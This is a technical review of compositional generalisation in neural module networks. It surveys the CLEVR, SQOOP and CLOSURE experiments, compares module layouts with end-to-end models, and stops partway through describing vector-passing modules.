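# Compositional generalisation in neural module networks: whether learned concepts and operators transfer to new words and reasoning patterns

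## What neural module networks are, and what counts as transfer

A neural module network answers each question by building a neural network for it from smaller, reusable networks called modules. Each module does one step, such as finding the red things in an image, picking out whatever lies to the left of them, or counting. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design and tested it on questions about images.

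Module networks are appealing because they could reuse what they learn. A system that has learned what "red" looks like and what "left of" means should be able to answer any question that combines them, including questions that were not in its training data. Researchers call the correct handling of new combinations of known parts compositional generalisation, or often systematic generalisation. Whether module networks have it depends a good deal on what is new and which part of the system has to handle it.

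### Questions about pictures, and CLEVR

In visual question answering, a system answers ordinary-language questions about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of this task in *VQA* and collected over 760,000 questions, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", about some 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes. Photographs are an awkward test of reasoning because so much about them is predictable. For example, a system that always answers "brown" when asked the colour of a bear will usually be right without using the image.

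Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built the *CLEVR* dataset to close that loophole. Its images are computer renderings of three to ten simple objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, in shiny metal or matte rubber and one of eight colours. Four spatial relations connect the objects: left, right, behind and in front. Software generated just under a million questions from templates for 100,000 images, and balanced the answers to make guessing less effective. A model that read only the question got about one in eight colour questions right, which is chance, but it scored 42% on counting questions because some bias remained.

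Every CLEVR question comes with a program, the sequence or tree of steps that spells out its meaning. Some steps apply a concept, such as red, cube or left of, which is a meaning tied to a word and true or false of objects. Others apply an operator, such as "and", "exists" or "count", which combines or summarises results. Every image comes with a scene graph, which lists all its objects with their properties and positions. Running the program on the scene graph gives the answer. Because the dataset supplies the correct program, known as the ground-truth program, researchers can give a system this program and test whether the rest of the system works.

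### One question, step by step

In CLEVR's notation, the question "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" becomes the program count(filter_color(red, filter_shape(cube, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(sphere, scene())))))), which reads from the inside out. The image might show a green sphere in the middle, with a red cube, a blue cube and a red cylinder to its left and a second red cube to its right.

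The table compares the exact functions, run on the scene graph, with learned modules like those Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) built for CLEVR in *Transparency by Design*. Their modules exchange attention maps, which are grids laid over the image. The number in each cell, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that spot fits the description so far.

| Step | Exact function returns | Learned module receives and returns |
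|---|---|---|
| scene | all five objects | no module; the starting map is 1 everywhere |
| filter_shape: sphere | the set containing the green sphere | receives image features and the starting map; returns a map that is high on the sphere |
| unique | the green sphere as a single object | no module; the map passes on unchanged |
| relate: left | red cube, blue cube, red cylinder | receives image features and the sphere map; returns a map that is high left of the sphere |
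| filter_shape: cube | red cube, blue cube | receives image features and the last map; returns a map that is high on the two cubes |
| filter_color: red | red cube | receives image features and the last map; returns a map that is high on the red cube |
| count | 1 | receives image features and the last map; returns features from which a final classifier picks "1" |

A filtering module multiplies the image features by the incoming map, cell by cell, so that regions with scores near zero are suppressed, and then computes a new map from what remains. The relation module must combine information from across the image, since an object at the far right can affect which regions at the opposite edge count as "left of" it. Mascharka and colleagues used fixed operations for "and" and "or" instead of training them. At each cell, "and" takes the minimum of the two maps' scores and "or" takes the maximum,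 so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.2 for "and" and 0.9 for "or".

These scores are soft rather than a hard yes or no because training adjusts the network in small steps by following a gradient, which a hard decision doesn't provide. Many attention mechanisms force the scores in an image to sum to one, so two cars get a half each, while a single car gets one. This makes the scores a poor basis for counting, so Mascharka and colleagues dropped the constraint.

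### From a parser to a program generator

In the 2015 design, Andreas and colleagues ran each question through an off-the-shelf grammatical parser and removed words such as "the", so that "is there a circle next to a square" became is(circle, next-to(square)). Fixed rules then turned the expression into a layout, which specifies how the modules connect for that question. Words at the ends of the expression's branches became "attend" modules, which search the image for one thing. Words in the middle became "re-attend" modules, which move an attention map (for example, upwards for "above"), or "combine" modules, which merge two maps. The last module was "measure" for yes-or-no questions and "classify" for the rest.

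To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red regions and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle map upwards, an "and" module keeps the part that overlaps the red regions, and a "measure" module answers yes if anything is left. The modules learn these behaviours only from images, questions with their layouts, and answers. The name "red" is just a label, and the module with that name learns to detect red things because the same weights are used in every question containing the word.

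To test this, Andreas and colleagues made SHAPES, a small dataset of coloured shapes with 244 distinct yes-or-no questions and 15,616 question-image pairs. The module network scored 90.6%, against 63.0% for always giving the most common answer and 65.3% for a conventional network. They also ran what may be the earliest transfer test for these systems. They removed every question that needed six modules from training, then tested the network on those questions. It got 89.7% of them right, compared with 85.2% when six-module questions were included in training. The result is encouraging but narrow, because SHAPES uses only eight distinct modules and the dataset supplied the correct layouts. The experiment shows that modules can work in longer chains than those used in training, but it doesn't test whether a system could find those chains itself.

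The system's weakness was finding layouts. On real photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, and the system reached 54.8% only with a second network that read the whole question. Parsing got worse as questions got longer. When Johnson and colleagues tested a follow-up version of the parser-based system on CLEVR, it used a default layout that ignores the question's structure for 28.9% of questions, compared with 7.8% on photographs.

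Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) introduced End-to-End Module Networks in *Learning to Reason*. The system replaces the parser with a program generator, a learned network that turns a question into a program. The program is a list of module names that determines the layout. Choosing a layout is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it. Hu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to minimise the expected loss over layouts, L = E[loss(l)] with l drawn from p(l | question), which makes layouts that lead to right answers more probable.

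Trained from scratch, the model reached only 69.0% accuracy on CLEVR and scored at chance on questions comparing a property of two objects. Accuracy rose to 83.7% when the generator first imitated layouts derived from the ground-truth programs and then explored on its own. The 2015 modules, given the same derived layouts, scored 72.1%.

Module networks still depend on supplied programs, which *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) identifies as a limit on how well they generalise. However, a small share of the available programs can be enough for high accuracy. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) trained a program generator on 18,000 of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 programs and reached 95.4% accuracy, against 96.9% with all of them. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) traces the development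 from this work to neuro-symbolic models, some of which run the program by fixed logical rules. More recent descendants such as ViperGPT write the program as Python code that calls ready-made vision models.

### What passes between modules

Johnson and colleagues (2017) also changed the modules themselves. Their modules all share one generic architecture, and each outputs a feature tensor of 128 × 14 × 14 numbers instead of an attention map. The tensor holds 25,088 numbers, while an attention map on the same grid holds 196. Only the module at the start of the program receives the image, so these tensors must carry any image information the later modules need.

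An attention map encodes location and very little else, but a tensor can also carry incidental detail, which could affect transfer. If the "red" module always followed the "cylinder" module in training, it might learn to rely on traces of "cylinder" in its input and then work poorly after "cube". In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) suspected that a similar problem explained why their tensor-passing modules did badly in unfamiliar arrangements.

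Attention maps don't guarantee transfer either. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the module searching for a red metallic thing also used the word "right" from elsewhere in the question, apparently because the next step would look to the right of the object, which made the left half of the image the better place to search. They present this as useful flexibility, and it does help accuracy, but it looks like a problem for transfer because the search for red things now depends on the rest of the question.

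Ordinary test scores do not show which design is better in this respect. On CLEVR, Mascharka and colleagues reached 99.1% with attention maps, Johnson and colleagues reached 96.9% with tensors, and FiLM, an end-to-end model (one network from image and question to answer, with no explicit program), has a reported 97.7%. All three models were tested on questions from the same generator that produced their training questions, so any benefit of separate modules has to be shown on other tests.

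### Why the parts ought to transfer

One reason to expect transfer is that a few concepts combine into many questions. CLEVR's fifteen attribute values describe 96 kinds of object (3 shapes × 2 sizes × 2 materials × 8 colours). With four relations to choose from and both objects fully described, there are 96 × 96 × 4 = 36,864 questions of the form "Is there an X left of a Y?". A system that learned each question separately would have to see nearly all of them. A system with a separate part for each meaning would need to learn only nineteen concepts (the fifteen attribute values and four relations) and the operator "exists", and should then be able to handle any combination.

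Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, described a related property of human minds, which they called systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one and not the other. They explained this by arguing that we build both thoughts from the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs.

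The argument for module networks is weakest on that last condition. Building a network from modules does not ensure that each module works the same way in every question. Training rewards right answers to the training questions, and a module may help produce them in ways that fail on other questions. Johnson and colleagues observed in 2017 that a model that never sees a red cube has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. Transfer also depends on how the modules are connected. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) found in *Systematic Generalization* that modular networks beat end-to-end models at unseen pairings of objects, provided the layout suited the question.

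### Four kinds of novelty

"New" covers several different demands on a system. Four are worth keeping apart:

- A new combination of known parts. Training contained red cylinders and blue cubes, and the test asks "How many red cubes are there?"
- A new word. The system knows eight colours, and the test asks "How many orange cubes are there?"
- A new operator. The test asks "What colour is the object with a unique shape?", and no module finds the odd one out.
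- A known operator in a new role. The system has only ever counted objects, and the test asks "How many different colours do the cubes have?"

The boundaries depend on what the system already has. A new word may be only a new name for an old concept, as "box" is for cube, in which case only the program generator has to learn it. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that a system with loops and conditionals could find the unique shape by going through the shapes, counting the objects of each, and returning the one whose count is 1. For such a system, a question about the unique shape would be a new combination of known parts.

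The amount of training on the new kind of case also matters. A zero-shot test provides none. Many experiments add a second stage with some further training, which instead measures how quickly the system adapts.

### Where a failure can lie

A wrong answer to a novel question may come from the program generator, the modules, the perception of the image, or the rules of the executor. The executor runs the program on the image, using learned modules, fixed rules or both.

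In 2017, Johnson and colleagues trained their system only on CLEVR questions with short programs and tested it on questions with long ones. It scored 55.3%, below the 64.3% of a conventional network trained on the same questions. Its program generator produced programs that referred to the right objects but stopped too early. When they trained the generator further on questions of all lengths, without supplying programs and with the modules frozen, the score rose to 77.8%. Since the modules had not changed, much of the original error came from the programs.

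Modules can fail even when the program is correct, as Bahdanau and colleagues found in 2019 with tensor-passing modules that ran ground-truth programs. Perception is another possible source of error. This is clearest in systems that first turn the image into a list of objects and then apply rules to the list. If the object detector labels a red cube as a cylinder, the system will miscount the cubes even if its rules are correct.

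The rules can also be wrong for some questions. CLEVR's function "unique" raises an error unless it receives exactly one object, so a program that uses it to answer "How many cubes are left of the spheres?" fails on a scene with two spheres, though a person could easily answer. CLEVR also derives its spatial relations from the direction of the camera, and Johnson and colleagues found that people writing their own questions used "left" and "right" differently. An executor that applied CLEVR's definition perfectly would get some of those questions wrong.

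Giving the model the ground-truth program rules out the program generator as the source of an error, and giving it the scene graph rules out perception. Correct answers also need checking, because a model can reach them without following all the reasoning in the question. The CLEVR paper gives the example "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", asked of a scene in which both cubes are brown, so a system that ignores the cylinder still answers correctly. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell as the length of the shortest program that would give the same answer grew, but did not appear to depend on the length of the full program.

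## Known relations between unfamiliar pairs of objects: the SQOOP experiments

SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) tests new combinations of known parts in about the simplest possible form. Bahdanau and colleagues built the dataset in 2018, reasoning that anyone who knows what a violin, a car and "under" are can check whether there is a violin under the car, however rarely the question comes up. Each 64 × 64 pixel image instead holds five characters in random positions, drawn from the 26 letters and 10 digits. Every question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is there an S above a T?" That makes 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing scores 50%.

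### Fitting the training data without the relation

For each character named first in a question, Bahdanau and colleagues randomly picked a set number of partners to be named second, and trained on all four relations between them. The number of partners sets the difficulty. With all 35, training includes every question. With one, G might be the only character paired with A when A is named first, so training has 144 distinct questions and the test has the other 4,896. The training set always has a million examples, so fewer partners means more images per question (about 7,000 with one partner).

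With one partner, the second name is redundant, because a question that begins with A always ends with G. A network can then score perfectly on the training questions by learning 144 separate patterns, such as "an A to the left of a G", without a notion of "left of" that applies to anything else. It could even ignore the word G. Neither approach helps when the test asks about an A and an M. With 18 partners there are 2,592 patterns to memorise, which presumably makes it easier to learn the relation once and reuse it. Random sampling also makes the one-partner version harder, because about a third of the characters will never be named second in training, so some test questions will name a familiar character second for the first time.

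Bahdanau and colleagues also ruled out the simplest shortcuts. When the answer to "Is there an A left of a G?" is no, the image still contains an A that is left of something and a G that has something to its left. A model that checks only one of the two characters gets such questions wrong.

### Generic models and module networks compared

The SQOOP experiments compared module networks with four end-to-end models, labelled "generic". Conv+LSTM joins a summary of the image to a summary of the question. Relation Network compares every pair of image regions, and FiLM uses the question to rescale and shift the image features layer by layer. MAC applies a similar processing unit twelve times, and each time it can attend to different words of the question. The module networks had three modules, one for each of the two object words and one for the relation word.

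Bahdanau and colleagues first published the results in a short workshop paper, which gives accuracy on both the training questions and the unseen pairs when each character has one partner. "Tree" and "chain" are two ways of connecting the three modules, and "Find" and "Residual" are two module designs. All four are explained below.

| Model | Training questions | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Conv+LSTM | 97.9% | 64.4% |
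| Relation Network | 95.6% | 63.1% |
| FiLM | 100% | 66.6% |
| MAC | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Module network, tree (Residual) | 100% | 100% |
| Module network, tree (Find) | 100% | 99.7% |
| Module network, chain (Find or Residual) | 98.7–100% | 50.5–54.1% |

Every model learned the training questions, but only the tree-shaped module network could answer the rest. In the longer version of the paper, MAC did better, averaging 86.3% with one partner, 90.8% with two and 99.5% with 18. FiLM scored 65.3% with one partner and also improved as partners were added. With all 35 partners, both models were more than 99% accurate. Even with 18, though, some runs of each got about 2% of questions wrong, which Bahdanau and colleagues count as a failure on questions this simple. The tree solved every version. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) repeated the one-partner experiment in *How Modular Should Neural Module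 Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* and found the same pattern, with 99.8% and 99.96% for trees with the two kinds of module, 84% for MAC and 70% for FiLM.

MAC did much better in some runs than in others, which its average does not show. In 3 of 15 runs it got only about 0.5% of the one-partner test questions wrong, while FiLM got about 30% wrong in every run. Bahdanau and colleagues found that in the successful MAC models, one unit focused on the first object word and another on the second. So a generic model can solve the task if it happens to process the two words separately, but nothing in its training pushes it to do so.

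### Three ways to wire the same modules

The tree could owe its success to having a module for each word or to the way the modules are connected. To find out which, Bahdanau and colleagues built three networks that assign the words to modules in the same way and differ only in layout. For a question about objects X and Y and relation R, the layouts are:

- Tree: R( X(image), Y(image) )
- Chain: R( Y( X(image) ) )
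- Chain with shortcut: R( Y( X(image), image ), image )

In the tree, the X module and the Y module each process the image independently, and the R module compares their outputs. In the chain, only the X module receives the image, and each later module works from the previous module's output. The shortcut gives the later modules the image as well.

With one partner per character, the chain did barely better than guessing, and it still failed badly with 18 partners. Changing the order of the words in the chain made little difference. The chain with a shortcut did much better than the plain chain, but only about as well as the generic models.

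The likely reason is that the chain's X module must pass on the position of Y as well as that of X, because its output is all that the Y module receives. If A only ever appears with G in training, the A module can fit the training data by preserving information about G and discarding the rest. When a test question then pairs A with M, the information about M may be missing or in a form the M module was not trained on. In the tree, the M module reads the image directly, regardless of the other character. Its weights are the same whether M is named first or second, so the tree can also handle characters that were never named second in training. The R module receives two separate results. Even when each character has only one partner, "left of" appears in 36 training questions, so the simplest rule that fits them all depends on the two positions, not on the characters' identities.

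The shortcut lets the chain's M module find M on its own, but the module still has to encode both objects' positions in a single output, and the R module has to separate them.

The chain can represent the task, since it learned to answer SQOOP questions easily when training included every pair. But training on only some pairs does not push it toward a solution that works on the others. Bahdanau and colleagues trained five chain networks on the one-partner questions and found that their answers on unseen pairs agreed barely more than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement). The training data seems to have left their answers to new questions more or less arbitrary.

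The layout mattered more than the internal design of the modules, since the tree worked with both module designs and the chain worked with neither. In the Residual module, which Johnson and colleagues introduced for CLEVR, each word has its own set of weights. In the Find module, adapted from Hu and colleagues, all words share the same weights and each word supplies only a list of multipliers for the features.

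### Learning the layout

The tree network has two things decided for it in advance: the layout and the word that controls each module. Bahdanau and colleagues asked whether training could find either of them. For the layout, they let the network combine the tree and the chain, using the same modules in both, and learn how much weight to give each:

p(yes) = p(tree) × p(yes | tree) + (1 − p(tree)) × p(yes | chain)

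They started p(tree) at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran each setting five times. The table gives average accuracy on unseen pairs, with the final value of p(tree) in brackets.

| Module and partners in training | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 1 partner | 68.1% (0.08) | 98.4% (0.56) | 99.8% (0.96) |
| Find, 1 partner | 52.5% (0.00) | 99.2% (0.94) | 99.6% (1.00) |
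| Residual, 18 partners | 96.0% (0.59) | 99.8% (0.99) | 99.9% (1.00) |
| Find, 18 partners | 94.9% (0.02) | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.9% (1.00) |

The starting value mattered most. Networks that started at 0.9 always kept the tree, and those that started at 0.1 usually ended with the chain. The exception was the Residual network with 18 partners, where three of the five runs moved to the tree.

The formula shows why training can leave the choice between tree and chain unresolved. A small increase in p(tree) raises the probability of the right answer only if the tree gives that answer a higher probability than the chain does. On the one-partner questions, both layouts can fit the training data almost perfectly, so the difference is close to zero and training has little effect on p(tree). The tree does better only on questions that are not in the training data.

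The Residual network that started at 0.5 with one partner never settled on a layout, yet it got 98.4% of unseen pairs right. Bahdanau and colleagues tested its two halves separately and found that the tree half was about 99% accurate and the chain half about 60%. If the correct answer is "yes", and the tree gives it a probability of 0.99 and the chain 0.3, an even mix gives 0.645, so the network still answers correctly but with less certainty. In the earlier workshop version, which used a higher learning rate and fewer training steps, the same set-up moved to the chain and scored 57.0%. The outcome therefore depends on training details as well as on the starting point.

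The Find network that started with a weight of 0.1 on the tree and was trained with 18 partners is also puzzling. It ended with almost no weight on the tree but scored 94.9%, although a network fixed as a chain from the start did badly on the same data. The modules may have learned something useful while the tree still had some weight, and kept it after the weight shifted to the chain.

Bahdanau and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of the right layout is already generous. Their network chose between two layouts, whereas the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with question length.

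### Learning which word controls which module

In the second experiment, they fixed the tree and let each module learn which words to use. Each module's word vector was a weighted average of the vectors for X, R and Y, with weights that summed to one and started out fairly even. They ran this version at least ten times per setting, always with Find modules.

With one partner per character, the model averaged 72.8% on unseen pairs, and results varied widely between runs. With two partners, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth got 26% of questions wrong. With 18 partners, all ten runs succeeded. MAC, which also has to work out which words to attend to, did better on average with one partner, but with two it succeeded in only one of ten runs.

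To see what separated good runs from bad ones, Bahdanau and colleagues scored how cleanly the two object modules divided the object words between them:

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over k in {1, 2} of α(k, w) / (1 − α(k, R))

Here α(k, w) is the weight that module k gives to word w. The division excludes any weight on the relation word R. Each object word has a largest share of attention from any one module, and κ is the smaller of these two shares. Suppose module 1 has weights of 0.6 on X, 0.1 on Y and 0.3 on R, and module 2 has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The largest share for X is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86, from module 1, and the largest for Y is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, from module 2, so κ is 0.71. The hand-set assignment scores 1. If both modules attend only to X, the score is 0.

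With one partner, high accuracy went with high κ. This makes sense because if A always comes with G, a module that blends the two words can do well in training by detecting the pair. Blending A with M then gives it a new input. With two partners, many networks did well with κ around 0.6, so a little variety in the data made a clean division less necessary.

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded from these results that modularity may not be enough, and that systematic generalisation may also need explicit priors (structure or starting values that favour the right solution) or regularisers (extra terms or constraints in training that do the same). The layout experiment supports this quite well, because most networks that started at 0.1 did not reach the tree layout even with 18 partners. The evidence from word assignment is weaker, because the need for a prior almost disappeared once each character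 had two partners instead of one. Bahdanau and colleagues took this as a sign that a milder intervention, such as richer training data, may be enough.

### Does the tree give the answer away?

One objection is that the tree succeeds because its designers built the solution into it. Every SQOOP question consists of two objects and a relation, and the tree has the same structure. Bahdanau and colleagues called its success "somewhat unsurprising" for this reason in their workshop paper. D'Amario and colleagues argue that module networks can't be compared directly with generic models, since only the module networks receive the best layout.

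The chain's failure partly answers this objection. The chain has the same modules and the same hand-set words as the tree, so assigning words to the right modules is not enough. The designers also did not specify what an A looks like or what "left of" means, and the tree learned both from yes-or-no answers to 144 questions. SQOOP therefore shows that correctly connected modules can learn meanings that transfer. It is much weaker evidence that module networks beat generic models when both have to learn the structure.

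Even the right layout does not guarantee success. D'Amario and colleagues made a harder version of SQOOP in which each image contains only the two characters in the question, and each character appears with only one other character throughout training. This biases the images as well as the questions. The tree dropped to 84% with Find modules and 88.5% with Residual modules. MAC dropped to 66%, while FiLM rose to 77%. The tree may have done worse because a module for D that is trained only on images pairing D with G can learn to find "the character that isn't G", whereas in the original version it has to pick D out from a varied set of distractors.

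SQOOP is also limited because every question has the same layout in training and testing, so the relation module always receives the outputs of two object modules. It therefore can't be used to test how modules handle unfamiliar arrangements, which caused trouble for tensor-passing modules on CLOSURE.

### Learning programs under pressure

A real system has to produce a different layout for each question, so it needs a program generator. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, responded to the call for explicit pressure towards good structure. Their method borrows from a cognitive science theory of why human languages are compositional. In this theory, each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples, and the language becomes more regular over time because regular patterns are easier to learn from a small sample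 than arbitrary ones.

Vani and colleagues treat programs as such a language. They train a program generator and modules together on questions and answers, plus a small number of ground-truth programs. The generator then writes programs for a set of questions, and a new generator trains on those programs only briefly, so that it learns the regular patterns but not the quirks. The modules then adapt to the new generator, and the cycle repeats.

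The experiments used a version of SHAPES with seven question templates in training and five held out. All the models fitted the training data perfectly. With the best module design and 20 ground-truth programs, accuracy on the held-out templates was 60.5% with ordinary joint training and 85.8% with the repeated generations. With 135 programs, the figures were 69.2% and 97.1%. Part of the gain came from applying spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, to the new generator while it learned. Without the repeated generations, spectral normalisation made little difference.

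These results support the view that training needs a push towards compositional programs, and show that the push can be small. On ordinary CLEVR questions, 100 ground-truth programs were enough for about 96% accuracy, roughly what Johnson and colleagues had reached with 18,000. Vani and colleagues still needed some ground-truth programs, and described doing without them as "thus far infeasible" for visual questions.

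### Can modular structure emerge by itself?

More recent work has returned to SQOOP with networks that have separate modules but no layout. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) introduced SyncNet, in which six modules each handle part of the image and exchange messages over a shared channel. Each module has a phase, like the position of a clock hand, and messages pass most strongly between modules whose phases match. Nobody specifies which word belongs to which module or what order the modules work in.

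SyncNet scored 72.9% on unseen pairs with one partner per character, 81.1% with two and 96.3% with four. The best of the other models, which included FiLM and a transformer, scored 67.8%, 77.2% and 90.4%. With eight or more partners, the stronger models all did about equally well. However, Willems and colleagues did not include MAC, which averaged 86.3% with one partner and 90.8% with two in the experiments of Bahdanau and colleagues. The two studies used different training set-ups, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Still, SyncNet scored 27 points below the hand-wired tree with one partner, which suggests that dividing a network into modules gives only part of the benefit of the right layout.

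When Willems and colleagues swapped the image regions between a trained network's modules, accuracy on SQOOP fell to chance, so the modules had specialised to some extent. Giving all modules the same weights lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 67.0%, though the smaller number of weights may explain some of the drop. Using the content of the modules' states instead of their phases to choose which ones communicate worked about as well (72.5%), so the benefit does not seem to come from synchrony. The tests do not show whether any module learned a function it could reuse, such as finding a particular character. These modules divided the work by image region, whereas the tree transferred because its modules divided the work by word.

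Other studies also find that specialisation can appear without supervision, at least under suitable conditions. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons that compete during training become specialised on image classification. The experiments have no held-out pairings, so they don't directly test generalisation to new combinations. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) is closer to the SQOOP question. It uses a training penalty modelled on the noise in biological neurons, which leads a network to develop separate parts. On artificial tasks that combine several functions, modular networks handled unseen combinations, while fully connected ones did much worse. The structure emerged with the help of the penalty, which fits the conclusion that Bahdanau and colleagues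 drew in 2018.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, found that specialised modules help a great deal when a task has many underlying rules, but much less when it has few. They also found that modules trained without guidance often don't match those rules, and that a few modules can end up doing most of the computation.

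## Known phrases in unfamiliar contexts: the CLOSURE tests

SQOOP questions all have the same structure and differ only in the characters they mention, whereas the CLOSURE dataset varies the structure. Bahdanau and colleagues built CLOSURE in 2019 as an extra test for models trained on CLEVR. Its questions use CLEVR's images and vocabulary but put certain phrases in new positions within the question.

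### A gap in CLEVR's sentence patterns

CLEVR questions can identify an object through its relation to another object. A spatial phrase uses position, as in "the cube left of the sphere". A matching phrase uses a shared property, as in "the cube that is the same size as the sphere". CLEVR has four matching relations, for size, colour, material and shape.

CLEVR's templates use spatial phrases much more freely than matching ones. A question can chain up to three spatial relations, and spatial phrases also occur with "and" and "or" and in questions that compare two objects. A matching relation occurs only in questions whose program is a single chain, and it is always the only relation in that chain. In a workshop version of the paper, Bahdanau and colleagues say they don't know why CLEVR's designers restricted matching relations this way. The restriction let them test new combinations without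 changing the training data.

The CLOSURE tests replace the spatial relation in CLEVR question templates with a matching relation. They use seven of the resulting patterns, none of which CLEVR's question generator can produce. The name comes from mathematics, where the closure of a set under an operation is everything you can reach from the set by repeating the operation. Here the operation replaces one referring phrase with another.

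Two questions show the difference. CLEVR contains questions like "There is another cube the same size as the red cube; what colour is it?" The program is one chain:

- scene → filter_shape[cube] → filter_color[red] → unique → same_size → filter_shape[cube] → unique → query_color

CLOSURE contains questions like "There is another cube the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the sphere?" The program is a tree, with two branches that meet in a comparison:

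- Branch 1: scene → filter_shape[cube] → filter_color[red] → unique → same_size → filter_shape[cube] → unique → query_color
- Branch 2: scene → filter_shape[sphere] → unique → query_color
- Last step: equal_color(branch 1, branch 2)

The function query_color returns an object's colour, and equal_color checks whether two colours match. Branch 1 of the CLOSURE program is the entire CLEVR program. Many CLEVR questions also end in equal_color, but none of them use a matching phrase to pick out the objects. Anyone who can answer the CLEVR question and understands comparison should be able to answer the CLOSURE question.

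The seven tests follow these patterns:

| Test | Example of the pattern |
|---|---|
| Matching around spatial | Is there a cube the same colour as the sphere behind the cylinder? |
| Spatial around matching | Is there a cube behind the sphere that is the same colour as the cylinder? |
| Comparison | There is another cube the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the sphere? |
| Comparison + spatial | There is another cube the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the sphere left of the cylinder? |
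| And | What colour is the cube that is left of the sphere and is the same size as the cylinder? |
| Or | How many things are spheres or cubes that are the same size as the cylinder? |
| Or + spatial | How many things are spheres behind the cube or cylinders the same size as the red sphere? |

Each test has 3,600 questions. Bahdanau and colleagues also measured a baseline for every model on the most similar CLEVR questions, which have a spatial phrase where CLOSURE has a matching phrase. A model unaffected by the swap should score the same on both. The baseline was about 90% or higher in every case but one. The correct answer in the two "or" tests is always 1, 2 or 3, in roughly equal shares, so guessing among those three gets about a third right.

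### Correct and incorrect programs

The table gives zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five or ten training runs. MAC is the stronger of the two end-to-end models. Johnson and colleagues introduced the tensor-passing modules in 2017, and the vector-passing modules are a new design. The table shows results for each kind of module with programs from a program generator ("predicted") and with the ground-truth programs ("correct"). The generator was trained on the programs for all of the about 700,000 CLEVR training questions.

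| Test | MAC | NS-VQA, predicted | Tensor, predicted | Tensor, correct | Vector, predicted | Vector, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching around spatial | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| Spatial around matching | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
| Comparison + spatial | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
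| And | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 32.5 | 86.3 |
| Or | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 91.5 |
| Or + spatial | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 88.6 |
| Average | 73.8 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 94.4 |

FiLM, the other end-to-end model, scored 93.4% on the first test and between 34% and 66% on the rest.

NS-VQA (Neural-Symbolic VQA), which Yi and colleagues proposed in 2018, shows the program generator's failure most clearly. It turns the image into a list of objects and the question into a program, then runs the program on the list by exact rules. In these experiments it scored 100% on ordinary CLEVR questions and on every baseline. CLOSURE uses the same images and functions, so NS-VQA's errors there must come from wrong programs. It got only a third of the "and" questions right. On the "or" questions its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across runs, so some generators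 must have done far better than others trained on the same data.

The generator is a standard sequence-to-sequence network, which writes the program one symbol at a time based on the question and the symbols already written. In training, a function such as same_size never appears in the same program as "and", "or" or a comparison. A generator could therefore learn to put only spatial relations next to "and" without making more errors on the training questions, and this is presumably what happened. Bahdanau and colleagues tested one simpler explanation, that the generator failed because of unfamiliar wording. CLEVR's "and" joins bare phrases ("left of the cube and right of the sphere"), while CLOSURE's second phrase starts with "is". Removing the extra "is" made no difference.

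The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) still cites NS-VQA's 99.8% on CLEVR as evidence that symbolic structure helps when the images are clean and the space of programs is well defined. Both conditions hold for CLOSURE, where NS-VQA averages 77%. The exact rules carried over to the new questions, but a learned network has to choose which ones to apply, and the rules don't help when it chooses wrongly.

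Tensor-passing modules also fail when given the ground-truth programs, in which every step is correct and in the right order. They scored 64.9%, 44.8% and 47.9% on the three logical tests, against baselines of 99.0%, 94.4% and 93.1%. The 44.8% is not far above guessing. Bahdanau and colleagues found this remarkable, because networks were originally built from modules so that the modules could be recombined. With the same questions and programs, the vector-passing modules scored 86.3%, 91.5% and 88.6%. These scores are within about a point of their own baselines on the two "or" tests, but 12 points below on the "and" test.

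### Inside a vector-passing module

Instead of a tensor of 25,088 numbers, a vector-passing module hands the next module only 128. It works like this:

1. The module receives a learned code for its own function (such as same_size) and the output vectors of the one or two modules before it. Zeros fill any empty slot.
2. A small network converts these into multipliers γ and shifts β, one of each for every image feature. The formula γ = 2 tanh(γ̃) + 1, where γ̃ is the network's raw output, keeps the multipliers between −1 and 3, which Bahdanau and colleagues needed for stable training.
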